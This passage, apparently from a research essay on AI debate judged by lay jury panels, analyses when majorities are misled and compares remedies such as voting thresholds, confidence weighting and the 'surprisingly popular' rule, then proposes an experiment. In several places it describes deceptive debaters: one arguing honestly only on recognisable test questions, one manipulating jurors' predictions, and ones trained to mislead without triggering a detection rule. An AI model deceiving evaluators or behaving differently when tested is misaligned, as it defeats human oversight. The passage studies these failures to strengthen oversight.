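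J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. For jurors' results on the same question, ρ would be about 0.1 if 66% of jurors were right on half the questions and 34% on the other half. Applying the formula to each question and adding up gives the following.

| Questions | Jurors per question | Total votes | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 1 | 620 | 620 |
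| 62 | 10 | 620 | 326 |
| 10 | 62 | 620 | 87 |
| 4 | 155 | 620 | 38 |

Recruiting more jurors does not solve this. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.1, their votes can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent votes, and the test needs 189.

In the detective debates, for example, Liu and colleagues treated their 369 participants as independent and calculated that the difference between speaking orders would arise by luck less than one time in 1,000. But each of the four stories used only one speaking order. If order made no difference and some stories were easier than others, there would still be a one in six chance that the two easiest stories were the two in which the accuser spoke first.

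Carro and colleagues allowed for this problem when they analysed answers from the 89 people who read a debate and then answered a related question. The group's accuracy was 58%, and resampling whole topics instead of individuals gave an interval of 49% to 67%. That is about as wide as an interval that ignores topics, which suggests that the topics did not differ much in difficulty, though ten topics are too few to be sure.

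### From questions with answers to questions without

Even a large test shows only how jurors do on the kind of question it contains. A test needs questions with known answers, and these were often settled because the evidence became clear. An honest debater can point to that evidence. On a contested question, an honest debater may have only a long argument that rests on expert judgement, and jurors who did well on the test may do much worse.

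The tests could also underestimate a panel's accuracy if their tempting wrong answers make them harder than the questions the panel would really face.

A debater that can tell which questions are tests may also argue honestly when the organisers seem likely to know the answer and deceive the jury on the rest. Organisers could make the tests harder to recognise by using questions that are open at the time of the debate but will be answered within months, such as the result of a clinical trial still running. They would then have to wait for the results, and the method would not cover disputes that stay open for decades.

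Test questions are most useful when organisers can define a narrow class of questions in advance and draw both the tests and the real questions from it. If panels were wrong on 70% of a fair sample of past disputes about building costs, it would be reasonable to reverse the panel's verdict on the next such dispute. However, few classes of question are likely to be this uniform and to mislead panels this often.

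### Smaller panels and higher thresholds

Organisers who suspect a problem but cannot confirm it could use fewer jurors, or just one chosen at random. On a question where 45% of jurors are right, using one random juror raises the chance of a correct verdict from 16% to 45%. That is still below the 50% chance from a coin flip, so a smaller panel reduces the error on misleading questions but does not eliminate the problem.

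Whether a small panel is worthwhile depends on the questions that don't mislead jurors. If jurors are 55% accurate on those and 45% accurate on the misleading ones, a single juror beats a panel of 101 only when more than half the questions are misleading. Reversing the large panel's verdicts would then do better still. A small panel is more useful when jurors do very well on the easy questions and only slightly worse than chance on the others. In the mixture where jurors average 65%, a single juror is right 65% of the time, compared with 49% for a panel of 101 and 51% for that panel's reversed verdict.

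A higher threshold is another cautious option. Organisers could require two-thirds of the votes, or 68 out of 101, and otherwise announce no verdict.

| Jurors who would be right | Simple majority is wrong | Two-thirds rule: right | Two-thirds rule: wrong | Two-thirds rule: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 76% | 24% |
| 45% | 84% | Under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 55% | 16% | 1% | Under 0.1% | 99% |
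| 70% | Under 0.1% | 76% | Under 0.1% | 24% |

The rule prevents nearly all wrong verdicts when slightly fewer than half of jurors believe the correct side, but it does little when 70% believe the wrong side. It also blocks nearly all correct verdicts when slightly more than half believe the correct side. The rule is worth using if a wrong verdict is much worse than no verdict, but it does not help if somebody has to choose between the two answers today.

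According to *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984), the best voting threshold depends on the panel's size, its members' ability and any prior reason to favour the status quo. Suppose a proposed change has only a 10% chance of being right before the vote, and each of 101 jurors is 55% accurate. By the weighting formula, the change becomes more likely right than wrong once it gets 56 votes. If the jurors are only 45% accurate, every extra vote for the change makes it less likely to be right, and no threshold chosen this way will help.

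A large majority is also weaker evidence when organisers don't know how accurate the jurors are. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) simulated many two-answer questions that differed in how far they misled people. Majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, but majorities of 55% were right only slightly more than half the time, even in large samples.

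### Confidence and the surprisingly popular answer

Weighting votes by confidence helps if jurors who are right feel surer than jurors who are wrong. This was true on average in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, where a confidence-weighted vote did slightly better than a plain one. Keeping only people who were at least 75% confident after the debate raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85% brought accuracy to 75.0% but left only about 28% of the judgements. On Koriat's misleading questions, however, the people who were wrong felt surer, so weighting by confidence would have made a wrong verdict more likely.

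Prelec and colleagues propose that jurors also predict how other people will vote. The panel then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than its members predicted.

Their main example is the claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people vote yes, and 90% would have done so if Philadelphia really were the capital. People know roughly what these two percentages are but not which one applies, so they predict a yes vote somewhere between them. The actual yes vote of 60% is lower than predicted, which makes "no", the correct answer, more popular than predicted.

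Votes and confidence alone aren't always enough to detect and repair a panel below one half, even if jurors reason perfectly. Prelec and colleagues prove this by comparing a model of the Philadelphia question with a model of the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The average predictions below follow from the probabilities in their models.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
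|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence and differ only in the predictions, so any rule based on votes and confidence alone must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) also cites later results on how hard it is to learn the truth without such predictions.

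Over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where the researchers also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The improvement was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, although the researchers had chosen the general-knowledge questions so that majorities would be wrong on about half of them. People usually predicted a nearly even split on those questions, so their predictions gave the rule little information.

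The artworks show that professionals need this help too. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, and a majority vote had only a 10% chance. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price even when only about a quarter of them voted for one.

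In an AI debate, the rule works if the jurors who see through a false argument also realise that most others will not. If the panel predicts that 70% will vote for the wrong answer and only 60% do, the correct answer wins. If hardly anyone notices the deception, jurors might predict 80% support for the wrong answer when 90% vote for it, and it then wins under the new rule as well. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds the best answer given the evidence people have, and that this evidence may be misleading.

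None of Prelec and colleagues' studies involved a debate, and a debater could try to manipulate jurors' predictions of how others will vote. If a liar told jurors that most people find its answer hard to believe, they would predict less support for that answer, and the actual vote could more easily exceed the prediction. Jurors could also manipulate the predictions by predicting few votes for the answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this, but rewards would not stop a debater from misleading jurors who predict honestly.

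### Talking before the vote

Discussion would repair a panel below one half if the jurors who were right could persuade the others. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith tested a simple form of discussion in *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021). In each of 60 trials, 20 people answered a question with two options, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science improves our lives. They then saw how the others had voted and could change their answers.

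Groups that started with a correct majority gained 9.3 percentage points in accuracy on average. The 26 groups that started with a wrong majority lost 6.3 points on average, with 17 becoming less accurate and only 4 improving. In one trial, 53% of people initially chose the wrong answer, and 74% chose it after seeing the votes. An observer would have taken the larger majority as a sign that the group had become more reliable.

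This happened even though people who were wrong changed their answers more often (21%) than people who were right (13%). People seldom leave a majority, so most changes add to it. In the model that Becker and colleagues use, a correct minority can be expected to win only if its members are influential enough to make up for being outnumbered. Each of them must have more than 1.5 times the influence of a majority member against a majority of 60%, and more than four times against a majority of 80%.

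The participants saw only one another's votes. Arguments could give a correct minority the extra influence it needs, but when lay readers in the experiments by Carro and colleagues could exchange arguments, their accuracy hardly changed. Becker and colleagues recommend that groups that have to vote do so independently, and that members who must talk first share facts but not opinions.

Asking for estimates instead of votes does not fully solve the problem either. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues reanalysed, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. At first, 74% gave a figure below 600. After they saw one another's estimates, the average rose from 435 to 466, closer to the truth, but the share below 600 also rose, to 84%. Averaging is safer than counting votes here, because the larger majority would make the group look surer of its mistake, but the average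 would still have put the meal below 600.

### Speaking order and directed attention

If half the jurors hear the debaters in one order and half in the other, the panel's majority will usually be right only if jurors' average accuracy over the two orders is above one half. If 55% are right with one order and 35% with the other, average accuracy is 45% and the majority will usually be wrong. Comparing the two halves would also help show whether speaking order has a large effect, which Kovařík and Carey suggested as a warning sign. But with about 50 jurors in each half, a standard test would detect a true difference of 22 percentage points only about 60% of the time.

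Organisers could also tell jurors what to look for. In the detective debates, people whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether directing people to such evidence improves accuracy. It may not, because some stories probably had clearer physical evidence than others, which would make people both more likely to mention it and more likely to be right. A lying debater could also find physical evidence that seems to support its side.

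### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Existing experiments cannot show how often panels are below one half, because they have too few jurors per question or too few questions. A better experiment would draw 120 questions at random from a published list of disputes, such as all the clinical trials in some field that will report within a year. Nobody could pick questions because they were easy or misleading, and the answers would arrive after the debates.

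Each question would have three debates, one between equally skilled debaters and two in which one debater is clearly stronger. The stronger debater would argue each side once. Since nobody would know the answers yet, the researchers would label afterwards which debate had the stronger debater on the correct side. Beforehand, they would measure how much stronger that debater is, in debates on other questions with other lay judges. Repeating the experiment with debaters trained against lay jurors would test whether training makes the problem worse.

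For each debate, 101 people drawn by lot would read the transcript, half in each order, and vote in secret. As in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, each person would judge a single debate and give an opinion beforehand. But the researchers would not balance correct and mistaken beliefs, because they also need to know what share of people start out wrong.

If 40% of the population would answer a question correctly, the majority of a 101-person jury will be wrong about 98% of the time. At 45%, it will be wrong 84% of the time. If a fifth of the 120 questions were misleading, the researchers could estimate that share to within about seven percentage points. The design needs 36,360 judgements, and basic pay would come to about $164,000 at the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid for a 15-minute session with one debate.

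If panel accuracy fell below one half on only a few questions in any of the debates, the optimists would be right about this class of questions. If it fell below one half on many questions, but only when the stronger debater argued for the wrong answer, the skill gap would be the main problem. If it fell below one half on many questions even with equal debaters, while average accuracy stayed above one half, the type of question would matter most.

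The same data could show whether organisers can identify misleading questions without knowing the answers. Jurors would also report their confidence and predict how others would vote. The researchers would use half the questions to develop a rule for which verdicts to reverse, based on those reports, the size of the majority and how much the vote changed with speaking order. They would then test the rule on the other half. If it flagged ten verdicts and nine proved wrong, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because coin tosses would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. Organisers would have to retest the rule whenever the debaters changed, because debaters trained against it would have an incentive to mislead jurors without triggering it.
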